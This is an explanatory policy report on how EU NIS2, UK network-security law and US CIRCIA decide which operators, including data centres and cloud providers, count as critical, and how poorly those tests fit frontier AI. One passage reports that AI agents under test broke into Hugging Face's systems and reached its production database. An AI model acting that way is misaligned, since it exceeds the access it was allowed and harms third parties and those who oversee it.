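# How security laws designate critical digital services and compute providers, and whether the methods fit frontier AI

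## What designation does and the terms it uses

Security laws for critical services require the operators of services that a society depends on, such as power grids, hospitals and internet exchanges, to protect their computer systems and report incidents to the authorities. The European Union's main law of this kind is *Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2022), usually called NIS2 (NIS stands for network and information systems). The UK has NIS Regulations from 2018, and a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would extend them was still before Parliament at the end of November 2026.

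None of these laws applies to everyone. The UK government's *Summary of the Bill* says the regulations cover services so essential that their disruption would affect daily life, not the whole economy. Compliance and supervision both cost money, and the government estimates that the bill will cost just under £150 million a year. Legislators therefore have to decide whom to bind and define that group in terms that companies and regulators can apply.

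Designation is any legal step that brings an operator under such a law, whether or not an official is involved. The Dutch version of NIS2 has been in force since 15 August 2026 and covers an estimated 8,100 organisations plus government bodies, according to Legal 500's *Dutch NIS2 Implementation Completed* (2026). Many of them are covered by operation of law, which means that a company that fits the law's description has the duties even if no one has notified it. Ministries designate others by individual decision.

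An operator covered by NIS2 must register its contact details, internet address ranges, sector and the member states it serves, and report any change within two weeks. It must also take at least ten security measures listed in the directive, including backups, access control, encryption policies and checks on suppliers. Its managers must approve those measures, and national law must make it possible to hold them liable if the operator breaks the rules. After a significant incident, the operator must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notification. Inspectors can visit "essential" entities before anything has gone wrong, but check "important" entities mainly after signs that they have broken the rules. Both classes can face fines.

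### The four building blocks

Legislators use some mix of a sector list, a definition of the service, a threshold and an authority's decision to determine which operators are regulated. A hypothetical regional hosting firm with 30 staff and modest revenue can illustrate what each one does. The firm owns one building with 1.5 megawatts of computing equipment and rents out rack space there, and the local hospital keeps its patient records in the building.

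Most laws start from a list of sectors in an annex. The EU's first network security directive, from 2016, listed seven: energy, transport, banking, financial market infrastructure, health, drinking water and digital infrastructure. Digital infrastructure meant internet exchange points, providers of the domain name system (the internet's address book) and registries of top-level domains such as .de. A firm renting out server racks was not covered unless its country had added data centres to the list, as five countries did. The directive's replacement, NIS2, lists data centre services for the whole Union.

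A definition then sets out what counts as the listed service. The European Union's NIS2 directive defines a data centre service by its buildings, power and cooling, and a cloud computing service by on-demand remote access to a "scalable and elastic pool of shareable computing resources". Our firm provides a data centre service today. If it starts selling virtual servers that customers can switch on and off from a web page, it also becomes a cloud provider. If it sells its building and only manages its customers' machines in someone else's building, it may be neither.

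A threshold excludes smaller operators. NIS2 generally covers listed types of operator only if they are at least medium-sized enterprises, so the hosting firm, with 30 staff and modest revenue, is too small. The UK bill would instead measure electrical capacity, with a threshold of 1 megawatt for most data centres, according to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*. The same firm would be covered under that test.

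The authority's decision comes last and can correct the result. A member state may bring a small operator under NIS2 if, for example, it is the only provider of an essential service in the country, or if its disruption could significantly affect public health. The hospital's records might be reason enough. This power covers only types of operator already in the directive's annexes, so an authority can waive the size threshold for a hosting company but cannot use the power to add a line of business that the annexes leave out. The authority also has to know that the hospital depends on the firm.

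### Proxies and the two kinds of error

Staff numbers and megawatts are proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for something harder to measure, in this case the damage that would follow if the operator failed. Proxies are attractive because they are easy to check. A company can count its own staff, and the result leaves little to dispute. But proxies also produce two kinds of error. Over-inclusion is covering operators whose failure or misuse would not cause the harm the law aims to prevent, and under-inclusion is missing operators whose failure or misuse would cause it.

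The table sorts four hosting companies under a rule that covers only medium-sized and larger firms.

| | Failure would cause serious harm | Failure would cause little harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Rule covers the operator** | Correct: a 200-person host on which several hospitals depend | Over-inclusion: a 200-person host of hobby websites |
| **Rule leaves the operator out** | Under-inclusion: a 30-person host holding one hospital's patient records | Correct: a 30-person host of hobby websites |

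Moving the threshold only trades one error for the other. If legislators lower it enough to cover the 30-person firm with the patient records, it also covers every 30-person host of hobby websites. To reduce both errors, they need a proxy that tracks the harm more closely or an authority that assesses firms individually.

Regulators have repeatedly encountered small operators that matter a great deal. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2019), a review of how member states had applied the 2016 directive, cites clinics and emergency medical services as an example. Each serves few people, so a threshold based on user numbers misses it, yet patients could die if a cyber incident closed it. The same review points to supply chains that depend on small firms. In the UK, attackers hit a supplier of pathology services to the National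 Health Service in June 2024. The attack led to more than 11,000 postponed appointments and procedures and contributed to a patient's death. The UK government cites it as a reason for letting regulators designate critical suppliers individually.

Thresholds cannot bring an organisation into scope if the law does not cover its sector. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* reports that Lord Birt has criticised the UK bill in the House of Lords for leaving out too much of the economy. He wants a single regulator with the power to recommend new sectors as threats emerge. The government has so far rejected both the criticism and the single regulator.

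### Why the EU changed method

The 2016 directive left the choice of operators to each member state. National authorities listed the essential services within the seven sectors and then looked for operators that met three tests. The operator had to provide a service essential to society or the economy, the service had to depend on network and information systems, and an incident had to be able to disrupt it significantly. Those that met all three became "operators of essential services". Under a recital of the directive, which the Cyber Policy Portal reproduces, states could identify them by publishing a list of names or by setting measurable criteria such as output or number of users.

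The number of operators named varied widely among the 25 states that had reported a figure by 2019, from 20 in Cyprus to 10,897 in Finland. The average was 633, but it falls to about 205 without Finland, which accounts for more than two thirds of the total. The European Commission attributed Finland's number to a method that included a very large part of the health sector. Some other counts are also odd given the countries' populations. Portugal named 1,250 operators while Spain, with several times the population, named 132, and Estonia named ten more than France.

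Part of the trouble was that the lists of services varied in length from 12 entries to 87. Estonia had a single heading for electricity supply, under which it could include practically any electricity company it thought essential, while Denmark listed production, transmission and distribution separately and Portugal left out production. Thresholds also differed. A company running the authoritative name servers (which hold the official address records) for 60,000 internet domains would have met the numerical threshold in Austria, Ireland, Malta, Slovakia and Sweden, but not in Denmark, Germany, Poland or the UK, where the threshold was 100,000 or 250,000 domains. Even a shared number would not have made designation consistent, since some states combined the number with other factors in a scoring formula and others used no thresholds at all.

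Under the directive, states were supposed to consult each other before deciding whether to designate a company active in several of them. Only two states did so comprehensively. Some were reluctant because they treated the names of their operators as classified information. States also did not have to give those names to the Commission, so it could not check whether they had treated similar companies alike.

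These figures show that countries were inconsistent, but not whether Finland covered too many operators or Cyprus too few. The Commission said that a gap in a national list did not necessarily mean the state had misapplied the directive. Still, the inconsistency alone was a problem for companies working across borders.

NIS2 replaced national selection with a common rule. Its seventh recital, in the text published by the law firm Hannes Snellman, sets company size within listed sectors as the uniform criterion, citing "wide divergences" between member states and the need for legal certainty. States can still add small operators with a key role, but they lost most of their discretion over the rest. The change makes the outcome more predictable and should bring similar companies under similar duties, but it may not select the right companies. If size is a poor guide to harm in some sector,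 the same error now applies in all 27 member states.

### Continuity, theft and misuse

These designation rules were all designed for continuity, meaning that services keep running. The UK regulations concern the systems an operator relies on "to keep the service running", in the UK government's words. The grounds on which an EU state can bring a small operator into NIS2 mostly concern disruption or how much others depend on the operator. Continuity is therefore well suited to proxies that track dependence, such as users, market share and, more loosely, company size.

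Continuity of service also matters for AI, since a hospital or bank can come to depend on a model as it depends on a cloud provider. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train general-purpose models at or near the highest current level of capability, also raise two concerns that have little to do with outages.

One is the theft of a model's weights, the numbers it acquired in training. Anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model without the developer's safeguards. A theft need not interrupt any service, and the developer's customers might not notice it. If the regional hosting firm rents part of its building to an AI developer that keeps a copy of its newest model there, an outage in that room would inconvenience a few engineers. A test based on dependence would therefore give the room no weight, even though a successful intruder could steal one of the most capable models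 in existence.

NIS2 addresses data theft from the operators it covers. It defines an incident to include any event that compromises the confidentiality of data, and for digital sectors a suspected malicious breach of confidentiality can be enough to trigger a report. A covered developer or host would therefore have to protect model weights along with its other data. The weakness is in the selection tests, which mostly measure how much others depend on an operator, not how valuable or dangerous its data would be if stolen.

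The other concern is misuse, which here includes harm a model does on its own as well as harm people do with it. The victim is usually a third party. On 27 November 2026 a cyber attack disrupted online services at the UK's Department for Work and Pensions. *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*, from IBTimes UK, reports that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said AI tools appeared to have enabled the attack. The government has not identified the tools. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and reached its production database. About 700 agents reportedly took part. A law aimed at the operator whose service failed would apply to the department and Hugging Face. To reach the source of the harm, it would need a test of what a model can do and who controls it, which staff numbers and megawatts of power do not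 measure.

British ministers began to address this concern in the cyber bill in October 2026. They first said they would look at how operators might identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an AI policy research body, objected in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that such a duty might bind only the victims, the operators of essential services, and not the AI companies. The government tabled an amendment on 19 October. Jack Miller's opinion piece for the broadcaster LBC, *Cyber security*, describes a clause that lets the government gather information when a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent causes an incident. When the MP Chi Onwurah asked for an example of what the clause would cover, the minister replied that he might have to write to her. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over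 foreign AI firms*, reads it as a much larger power, with very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world.

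## Sector annexes and the size rule

Most companies have to work out for themselves whether NIS2 applies to them. Under Articles 2 and 3, a company checks its type of business, its size, whether it is active in the EU, whether an exception makes its size irrelevant, and whether it is an "essential" or an "important" entity.

### From the annexes to a class

The directive's two annexes list types of entity by sector and subsector. Annex I covers energy, transport, banking, financial market infrastructure, health, drinking water, waste water, digital infrastructure, IT management for business customers, public administration and space. Annex II covers postal and courier services, waste management, chemicals, food, several branches of manufacturing, research, and the online marketplaces, search engines and social networks that the directive calls digital providers.

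The last column determines whether a business falls within a sector. The food entry, for example, covers only wholesale distribution and industrial production and processing, so it excludes restaurants. Many entries take their definitions from other laws. The EU's electricity market directive defines electricity producers, for instance, and most of the manufacturing entries refer to NACE, the classification that EU statisticians use to sort businesses.

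A company of a listed type must also be at least a medium-sized enterprise and provide services or carry out activities within the Union, wherever its headquarters are.

The European Union's directive covers some types of organisation regardless of size. It applies to all providers of public telecoms networks or services, top-level domain registries, domain name system (DNS) providers, companies that register domain names for customers, and trust service providers (businesses that issue things like electronic signatures and website certificates). It also applies to central government bodies, operators that a state has identified as critical under a companion directive, and small operators that a state brings in because others depend on them. States may add local authorities and educational institutions. The directive excludes public bodies that work in defence, national security or law enforcement.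 Annex I includes banks, but they follow the EU's separate rules on digital resilience in finance because, under Article 4, sector laws with equivalent duties apply instead.

The final step sorts the covered operators into the two classes. The table shows which class each main group falls into, before any member state moves a particular operator into the higher class.

| Type of operator | Small | Medium-sized | Large |
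|---|---|---|---|
| Most Annex I types, such as hospitals, power producers and data centres | Outside | Important | Essential |
| Annex II types, such as food and car manufacturers | Outside | Important | Important |
| Public telecoms networks and services | Important | Essential | Essential |
| DNS providers, top-level domain registries and "qualified" trust service providers | Essential | Essential | Essential |

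A carmaker with 100,000 staff is only an important entity, while a two-person DNS provider is an essential one and faces stricter supervision. The legislators evidently ignored size where they thought they knew which businesses mattered, and relied on the size formula everywhere else.

### The size formula

NIS2 takes its formula from Recommendation 2003/361/EC, in which the European Commission defined small and medium-sized enterprises, mainly so that officials could tell which firms qualified for aid and funding meant for them. The definition is generous for that reason. A small enterprise must have fewer than 50 staff, but it needs to keep only one of two figures, its annual turnover or its balance sheet total (roughly, the value of everything it owns), at or below €10 million.

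NIS2 needs the opposite of that definition, since it covers firms that are *not* small. Turning the test around also turns its "or" into an "and":

- **Small:** fewer than 50 staff, and turnover of at most €10 million *or* a balance sheet of at most €10 million.
- **At least medium-sized:** 50 or more staff, or turnover above €10 million *and* a balance sheet above €10 million.
- **Large:** 250 or more staff, or turnover above €50 million *and* a balance sheet above €43 million.

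Guides to NIS2 often wrongly shorten the threshold for a medium-sized enterprise to "50 staff or €10 million turnover". Under that version, the directive would cover a sweets wholesaler with 20 staff, a turnover of €40 million and a balance sheet of €6 million. In law, the wholesaler is a small enterprise and falls outside the directive, because its balance sheet is below €10 million. This error is most likely to affect trading firms, which sell a lot of stock but own little at any one time. The German statute avoids the error by stating that a firm with fewer than 50 staff must exceed both financial limits to be covered.

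The formula can also miss a firm with plenty of assets. An independent company that runs a 100-megawatt solar park with five staff, €60 million of equipment and €6 million a year in electricity sales would count as small, because its turnover is below €10 million.

Each person who works full-time for the whole year counts as one member of staff, and part-time and seasonal workers count as fractions. A firm that grows past a ceiling changes size class only after two consecutive accounting years above it, so a single year above it does not bring the firm under the directive.

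Under the recommendation, a firm must also count all the staff, turnover and assets of its linked enterprises, meaning companies that control it or that it controls, usually through a majority of the votes. If a stake is at least 25% but gives no control, the other company is a partner enterprise and its figures count in proportion to the stake. Venture capital funds, universities and some other investors can hold up to half of a firm without becoming partners, as long as they do not control it.

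Article 2 of NIS2 drops the recommendation's rule on public ownership, under which a firm normally cannot count as small or medium-sized if public bodies control 25% or more of it. Had the directive kept that rule, a publicly owned village waterworks with four employees would have counted as a large enterprise.

### Two firms worked through

A maker of generic medicines has 240 staff, a turnover of €60 million and a balance sheet of €30 million. It falls under the directive because Annex I lists pharmaceutical manufacturers under health and the firm has more than 50 staff. It is medium-sized, and therefore an important entity, because it has fewer than 250 staff and its balance sheet is below €43 million, even though its turnover is above €50 million. If it hires ten more people and keeps them for two years, it becomes an essential entity.

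If the 30-person hosting firm from the previous section has a turnover of €5 million and a balance sheet of €8 million, it counts as small and falls outside the law unless the state makes an exception because of the hospital.

Now a property group with 240 staff buys 40% of the firm. The group is a partner enterprise, so 40% of its staff, or 96 people, count towards the firm's total. The total rises to 126, and the firm becomes an important entity. If the group buys the whole firm, all 240 count, so the total is 270 and the firm becomes an essential entity, although the building and the hospital's records don't change in either case.

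The directive's preamble lets states soften this result when a firm is independent of its owners, particularly if it runs its own network and information systems. States can use this to exempt a firm that is covered because of its owner's size, but not to extend the rules to an independent firm whose failure would badly harm its customers.

### Christmas lights and solar panels

In 2026 technology lawyers told Politico about some unlikely businesses that seem to fall under NIS2, according to the Greek newspaper To Vima. Jurriaan Jansen, a partner at Norton Rose in Amsterdam, pointed out that the statistical classification to which the directive refers includes making Christmas tree lighting sets. A Dutch maker of Christmas lights that meets the size test would therefore be an important entity, like many chemical manufacturers. Jansen did not think it could be an essential entity under Dutch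 law, because an interruption would not endanger public safety. This is a lawyer's reading of the text, and the news report names no manufacturer that has had to register.

The food entry has similar effects. Andreas Daum of the law firm Noerr said that chewing gum wholesalers above a certain size are covered. Markéta Gregorová, a Czech member of the European Parliament, said the same of large ice cream makers, adding that "you probably wouldn't need them in a crisis". A German trade association reassured its members that artisan bakeries were not included.

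Some annex entries cover more than their purpose requires. The annex lists food production because a country needs food, but that entry also covers ice cream makers. Legislators could fix this with narrower entries, though they would have to decide product by product what people need in an emergency.

A Belgian member of the European Parliament complained in 2025 that large schools with solar panels were formally "producers" of electricity and so fell within the directive, at considerable cost to institutions that often have no cybersecurity staff. The Commission did not deny in its reply that schools could be affected. Education is not a sector in either annex, and Article 2 lets each state decide whether to include educational institutions. But the electricity entry has no minimum output, and the size test counts everyone the organisation employs, including staff who have nothing to do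 with electricity, so a school with 50 teachers and a few solar panels is covered. A school with 250 staff would be a large operator of an Annex I type, which on a literal reading makes it essential.

The hypothetical solar park can generate perhaps a thousand times as much, but it is not covered because it employs five people. The two tests are therefore both over-inclusive and under-inclusive within one line of Annex I.

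German landlords who pass on cable or internet service to many tenants through the service charge can count as telecoms providers, depending on how the lease is written. Daum said that no court or regulator had yet settled whether this brings them under the new rules. If it does, even small landlords will be covered, because the size rule does not apply to telecoms.

A Commission official defended the directive by pointing to its general exemption for small businesses and its lighter duties for less critical organisations, but neither is much help to a school with 250 staff. National authorities have looked for other ways to relieve such organisations. Belgium's cybersecurity centre considers that organisations generating power mainly for their own use are not meant to count as highly critical, according to the law firm Eubelius' briefing *The European Commission’s new cybersecurity package*.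 Germany's statute lets an organisation disregard activities that are negligible compared with its business as a whole.

The industry association DIGITALEUROPE (2026) wants the EU to go further and limit the scope to a company's core business. That would take the schools out of scope, but it could also exclude sidelines that outsiders depend on, such as a steelworks' power station that also supplies the neighbouring town. And if each country decides what is negligible, some of the inconsistency that NIS2 was supposed to remove will return.

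### How many organisations the rule covers

When the European Parliament adopted NIS2 in November 2022, Bart Groothuis, the Dutch member who had steered it through, said it would help around 160,000 entities tighten their security. By 2019, member states had named roughly a tenth as many operators under the 2016 directive. Germany's federal cybersecurity office (BSI) expects to supervise about 29,500 organisations, up from about 4,500.

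These are estimates of how many organisations fit the description. The directive required states to draw up lists by April 2025, but many were late in passing the necessary laws. Germany's took effect only on 6 December 2025, and To Vima describes company registrations there as notably slow. Brussels Signal's *EU takes France and Spain to court over cybersecurity law delay* (2026) reports that France and Spain had still not passed theirs in June 2026, when the Commission referred both to the EU's Court of Justice. A directive puts no duties on private companies until a state writes it into national law, so the size rule had no effect on companies in those two countries.

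The common rule seems to produce more even results in the states that have applied it. The Dutch estimate of 8,100 organisations equals about 450 per million inhabitants, and the German estimate equals about 350. That gap is far smaller than the one between Portugal and Spain under the 2016 directive.

### The January 2026 amendments

In January 2026 the European Commission proposed changing both the size classes and the annexes. In the preamble to its *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the Commission concedes that states have had trouble interpreting the scope of NIS2.

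The largest change is a new size class, the small mid-cap. It covers companies that are larger than medium-sized but have fewer than 750 staff and either a turnover of at most €150 million or a balance sheet of at most €129 million, according to heise online's *Cybersecurity*. An Annex I company in this class would normally be important instead of essential. The medicine maker could then grow to 700 staff without changing class. The lower limit stays the same, so a company with 50 staff would still be covered.

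DNS providers would lose their special treatment. Small ones would no longer be covered, and the rest would be essential only if they were bigger than a small mid-cap. The Commission justifies this by its goal of cutting administrative costs, including a 35% cut for small and medium-sized firms. It does not argue that small DNS providers have become less important. States could still include individual small providers that others depend on.

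The Commission wants to cover electricity producers only if their generating capacity exceeds 1 megawatt. This should exclude nearly all the schools, since a megawatt takes roughly 5,000 square metres of panels. Capacity is added up across all of a producer's sites, so a retailer with panels on twenty warehouses might remain covered. The Commission wants to reach producers with enough capacity to affect the grid's stability if an attacker shut down or took control of their generation.

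Capacity is a better proxy for that harm than the number of teachers. But the proposal adds the megawatt test to the size rule, so a producer is covered only if it passes both. As drafted, the amendment would exclude many of the producers that the size rule wrongly covers. The 100-megawatt solar park with five staff would still be outside, as would every other producer that the size rule wrongly leaves out.

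The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Directive* (2026) makes smaller changes to other entries. Long-term care would no longer count as healthcare. The proposal would also remove firms that only distribute chemicals and non-commercial hydrogen producers. Providers of the EU's planned digital identity wallets, which people will use to prove who they are online, would be essential whatever their size, and so would operators of transport infrastructure that states identify as strategic for the military. Operators of undersea data cables not already covered elsewhere would be added under the ordinary size rule. The proposal adds no entry for AI developers and does not change the manufacturing and food entries, which would still include makers of Christmas lights and ice cream.

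EUbusiness' *Brussels plans strengthened cybersecurity resilience* reports that the amendments would ease compliance for 28,700 companies, including 6,200 micro and small ones, and lower costs for 22,500 small mid-caps. *New cybersecurity package strengthens EU cyber resilience and capabilities*, on the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform website, describes the 22,500 as "another" group on top of the 28,700. That is probably a mistake, because 6,200 and 22,500 add up to 28,700.

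If so, nearly four fifths of the companies that benefit would stay under the directive but move to the lighter class. The 6,200 are probably mostly DNS providers, because the size rule already excludes most other small firms. The total also leaves no room for schools and other larger organisations that the 1-megawatt threshold would release, which suggests the Commission did not count them. According to Digital Watch's *EPRS reveals critical Cybersecurity Act impact assessment gaps*, the European Parliament's research service reviewed the impact assessment behind the whole package and found a strong case for reform but several gaps in the analysis.

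The NIS2 amendments have moved slowly. They accompany a much larger regulation on the EU's cybersecurity agency, certification and supply chains, which has received most of the attention. The Council of the EU's *Progress report* (2026), dated 22 May, shows that member states' officials had spent months on that regulation and planned to start reading the NIS2 changes only at the end of the month. Ireland, which took over the Council presidency in July, was to continue the work. In Parliament, Gregorová leads on both files. pv magazine's *EU inverter restrictions could shift from countries to individual high-risk suppliers* (2026) reports that the responsible committee had a draft report on the regulation by September. Kitson's *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China* (2026) reports that governments were still arguing about the regulation in early December and dropped a plan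 to label whole countries as cyber risks.

Neither the Council nor Parliament appears to have settled its position on the NIS2 amendments by then. States would have a year to apply them after adoption, so the new classes are unlikely to take effect before 2028. In October the Council agreed a position on a separate bill, the Digital Omnibus, which would change how covered companies report incidents under NIS2. According to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, governments want one reporting point in each country instead of a single one for the EU.

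The small mid-cap limits could also be negotiated. In a different simplification bill, member states pushed for limits of 1,000 staff and €200 million in turnover, as Agence Europe's *EU Member States want to broaden definition of ‘small mid-caps’* reported in September 2025. Adopting the same limits in NIS2 would take still more companies out of the essential class.

### CIRCIA, the American combination

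The United States has tried to combine size and sector differently. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will require covered organisations to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. Congress let the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) define which organisations are covered. It told the agency to consider the consequences of disrupting an organisation, how likely attackers are to target it, and whether an attack on it could disrupt critical infrastructure.

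A rule that CISA proposed in April 2024 would cover any organisation in sixteen critical infrastructure sectors that either exceeds the US government's small-business size standard for its industry or meets a criterion specific to its sector. The size standard ranges from 100 to 1,500 employees in some industries and from $2.25 million to $47 million in annual revenue in others.

The sector criteria are meant to cover smaller organisations. They include water systems serving more than 3,300 people, school districts with at least 1,000 students, hospitals with at least 100 beds, and the small rural hospitals that the US government classes as "critical access". A small hospital that is the only one in its area would be covered automatically, whereas in the EU a state would have to designate it individually. Most of these criteria count the people who depend on a service, which is a closer measure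 of potential harm than the number of employees.

The regional hosting firm would probably still not be covered, because storing a local hospital's records is not one of the criteria for information technology. Those criteria include supplying the federal government, making certain critical software and helping to run the domain name system.

CISA estimated that its proposal would cover 316,244 organisations, about twice the number Groothuis gave for NIS2, and cost industry and government about $2.6 billion over eleven years. The American duties are much lighter, however, because CIRCIA requires reports but no particular security measures. CISA argued that attacks on large organisations are more likely to have serious effects, that these organisations are better able to handle the paperwork, and that a size standard is easy to apply.

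Industry groups and some members of Congress who had worked on the Act objected that the definition was far too broad, mostly because of the size standard. CISA reads the sixteen sectors so widely that its examples of organisations outside them were advertising agencies, law firms and think tanks. A large company could therefore be covered even if nothing critical depended on it, which is hard to reconcile with the consequences Congress had told the agency to consider. Removing the size standard would answer that objection, but CISA would then need sector criteria that catch every large company that matters.

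The Act required a final rule by October 2025. CISA missed that date and moved its target to May 2026, saying it wanted to look at ways to reduce the burden and align the rule with other agencies' reporting requirements. No organisation has to report under CIRCIA until a final rule takes effect.

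## How cloud and online services are classed

A company can apply the size rule only once it knows what type of operator it is. A waterworks can usually find its type in the annexes easily. A technology firm can be harder to classify because it may rent out space for servers, manage its customers' own machines and sell software over the internet, and NIS2 defines each of those activities separately.

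### What counts as a cloud service

The definition of a cloud computing service has five main elements. Recital 33, in the text published as *NIS 2 Directive, Preamble 31-40*, explains each of them. (Recitals guide the reading of a directive but impose no duties themselves.)

- **On-demand administration:** customers can give themselves more server time or storage without anyone at the provider lifting a finger.
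- **Broad remote access:** customers reach the service over a network from ordinary devices, such as phones and laptops.
- **Scalable:** the provider can shift resources around, wherever they are, as demand goes up and down.
- **Elastic:** capacity grows and shrinks quickly with the workload.
- **Shareable:** many users share the same equipment, but the processing is separate for each.

A host fails the first element if its customers order a server by email and wait two days for a technician to install it. Shareability is harder to apply. The recital includes private clouds, which serve a single organisation, so the "users" can presumably be people inside one company. A firm that leases a hall of AI chips to one developer for five years is therefore hard to classify. The developer's engineers share the machines, but a fixed number of chips is not really an elastic pool. If the firm also runs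 the building, it at least provides a data centre service.

The recital counts applications as computing resources, along with servers and storage. It lists infrastructure as a service (rented servers), platform as a service (a ready-made environment in which customers run their own code) and software as a service (a finished program that customers use over the internet). Including software makes the class very wide. SCL's *UK Cybersecurity Reform* objects that nearly every digital service is now delivered as software as a service, so a definition based on these models could capture every application. It proposes that UK law separate true cloud services, meaning infrastructure and platforms, from programs that merely run on them. It also notes that the EU's Digital Markets Act and Data Act use similar definitions, so the problem extends beyond security law.

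That separation would exempt many harmless applications. It would also exempt a company that sells a hospital its records system as software and runs it on rented servers, because the separation depends on how a company delivers its program, which is a poor guide to how much damage the program's failure would do.

The UK bill rewrites the British definition but doesn't settle this point. The UK government's *Relevant digital service providers* (2025) says the new text adds broad remote access and self-service. In February 2026 ministers added separate meanings for "scalable", "elastic" and "shareable", in almost the same words as the EU recital. Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting)* (2026) records Conservative MP Alison Griffiths's warning that definitions tied closely to architecture "will age fast". The minister, Kanishka Narayan,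 replied that the text describes broad characteristics and that the government could adapt it later through secondary legislation. Baroness Kidron tabled an amendment, listed in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), on the separate question of whether the definition covers AI models.

### Buildings, delivery networks and IT support

NIS2's definition of a data centre service covers only buildings dedicated to computing equipment. Recital 35 also excludes data centres that a company owns and operates for its own purposes. A bank's own server building therefore doesn't count, though the bank has security duties for other reasons.

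The UK bill defines a data centre in much the same way but includes in-house sites if they are large enough. The UK government's *Data centres* calls these enterprise data centres and gives them a higher power threshold than sites that serve outside customers.

*Data centres* (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026), a briefing for British MPs, distinguishes four kinds of site: enterprise sites; co-location sites, whose operators rent out space; "hyperscale" sites built by the big cloud companies; and sites specialised for AI. The legal definitions fit co-location sites best. They do not distinguish AI sites from others, so an AI site's class depends on who runs it and for whom.

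A content delivery network is a set of servers in many places that keeps copies of websites and videos close to the people who view them. NIS2 covers such a network only if it works on behalf of other content and service providers. A streaming company that builds one solely for its own films would not meet the definition. The UK does not list these networks separately.

Managed service providers install, run or maintain other organisations' IT, on the customer's premises or remotely. If the work concerns cyber risk, the firm is a managed security service provider. The UK bill has a similar class, limited to ongoing management by a provider with access to the customer's systems. These firms matter because an attacker who breaks into one may get into all its customers' systems.

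The EU definition of a managed service provider applies to legal persons, so a furniture maker's own IT department is not one. If the group moves the same people into a subsidiary that looks after the group's computers, the subsidiary oddly appears to become a managed service provider, because it now manages systems for other legal persons.

### Marketplaces, search engines and social networks

NIS2 borrows two of its three platform definitions from other laws. EU consumer law defines an online marketplace as a service that lets consumers make contracts at a distance with other traders or consumers, so a web shop that sells only its own stock is not a marketplace, however large it is. The EU's 2019 regulation on fairness towards business users defines an online search engine as a service that lets people search in principle all websites, or all those in one language, on any subject, which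 excludes the search box on a newspaper's site.

The directive itself defines a social network as a platform on which users can connect, share, discover and communicate with each other across multiple devices. Because the definition joins those functions with "and", the provider of a service that offers only some of them could argue that the definition doesn't cover it.

### What each placement changes

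The European Union's 2016 directive put cloud services in one class with online marketplaces and search engines. The later directive split that class, as the correlation table at its end shows. It lists marketplaces and search engines in Annex II, along with social networks. It lists cloud services in Annex I with data centres and content delivery networks, and puts managed service providers under a separate heading in the same annex.

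As a result, a search engine with 100,000 staff is normally an important entity, while a cloud company with 300 staff is an essential one. Both must take the same kinds of security measures and report incidents by the same deadlines. But the authorities can make random checks on the cloud company, audit it regularly and appoint an officer to monitor it for a time. If it ignores their orders, they can seek to suspend its authorisation or temporarily bar its chief executive from managing it. The authorities need not have any of these powers over the search engine. The maximum fine under national law must be at least €10 million or 2% of the group's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for the cloud company, and at least €7 million or 1.4%, whichever is higher, for the search engine.

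A company that runs both a marketplace and a large cloud business is classed as "essential" in its entirety, but if it puts them into separate subsidiaries, the marketplace subsidiary is classed only as "important". Large technology groups can therefore influence their classification by how they structure their subsidiaries.

The UK kept the older grouping when it left the EU. Its 2018 regulations still class cloud services, online marketplaces and search engines as "relevant digital service providers", separate from operators of essential services. These providers were meant to be regulated lightly. Under the 2016 directive, authorities acted against them only on evidence of a breach of the rules, and member states could not add their own security requirements. Slaughter and May's *What will the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill mean for your organisation* names the Information Commissioner's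 Office, the data protection regulator, as the supervisor of digital providers, and describes enforcement under the network security rules in general as "limited to non-existent".

The class was also small. According to Solicitors Journal's *Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, the government estimated that 160 cloud providers, three marketplaces and no search engines met the requirements in April 2018. The absence of search engines probably reflects the 2016 directive's rule that a digital provider was regulated by the country of its main establishment, since the largest search companies ran their European business from other countries.

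The bill leaves cloud in this class but makes data centres an essential service overseen by Ofcom, the communications regulator. It puts managed service providers in a third class. Mondaq's *Data And Cyber School* reports that the Information Commissioner's Office, soon to become the Information Commission, will oversee them. The UK will rank a data centre above the cloud service that runs in it, while the EU gives both the same rank.

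### Which country supervises

Most operators under NIS2 answer to the member state in which they are established, so a group with companies in five countries deals with five authorities. Every provider of the digital services described here is an exception and answers only to the member state where it has its main establishment in the Union.

That is the country where the company mostly makes its cybersecurity decisions. If it makes them outside the EU, or if the location is unclear, it is the country where the company carries out its cybersecurity operations or, failing that, where it has the most employees in the EU. A provider with no establishment in the EU must appoint a representative in one of the EU countries it serves, and it then falls under that country's jurisdiction. If it appoints no one, any EU country it serves can take legal action against it.

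If an American cloud company makes its European security decisions in Dublin and owns a data centre in Frankfurt, Ireland supervises the whole business. The German authority can inspect the Frankfurt data centre only if Ireland asks for help, and only within the limits of that request. Germany can also ask Ireland to act, and Ireland needs a good reason to refuse.

The rule spares providers from having 27 supervisors for one service that works the same way everywhere. It also makes customers across the Union depend on one country's regulator, and on its parliament to pass the necessary law. France was late in passing its NIS2 law, so in June 2026 no such law applied to a cloud company with its main establishment in Paris, even for its customers in Germany.

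The UK bill instead covers companies that provide a listed service in the UK, wherever they are based. A company that serves both the UK and the EU will have a British regulator as well as its EU one.

### One building, two classes

The largest cloud companies run their services from their own data centres, so the same building can meet the definitions of both a cloud service and a data centre service. In the EU, Recital 35 describes data centre services as an addition to cover providers that do not offer cloud, which suggests that a cloud company's own data centres are part of its cloud service. However, the binding definition of data centre services in Article 6 does not exclude them.

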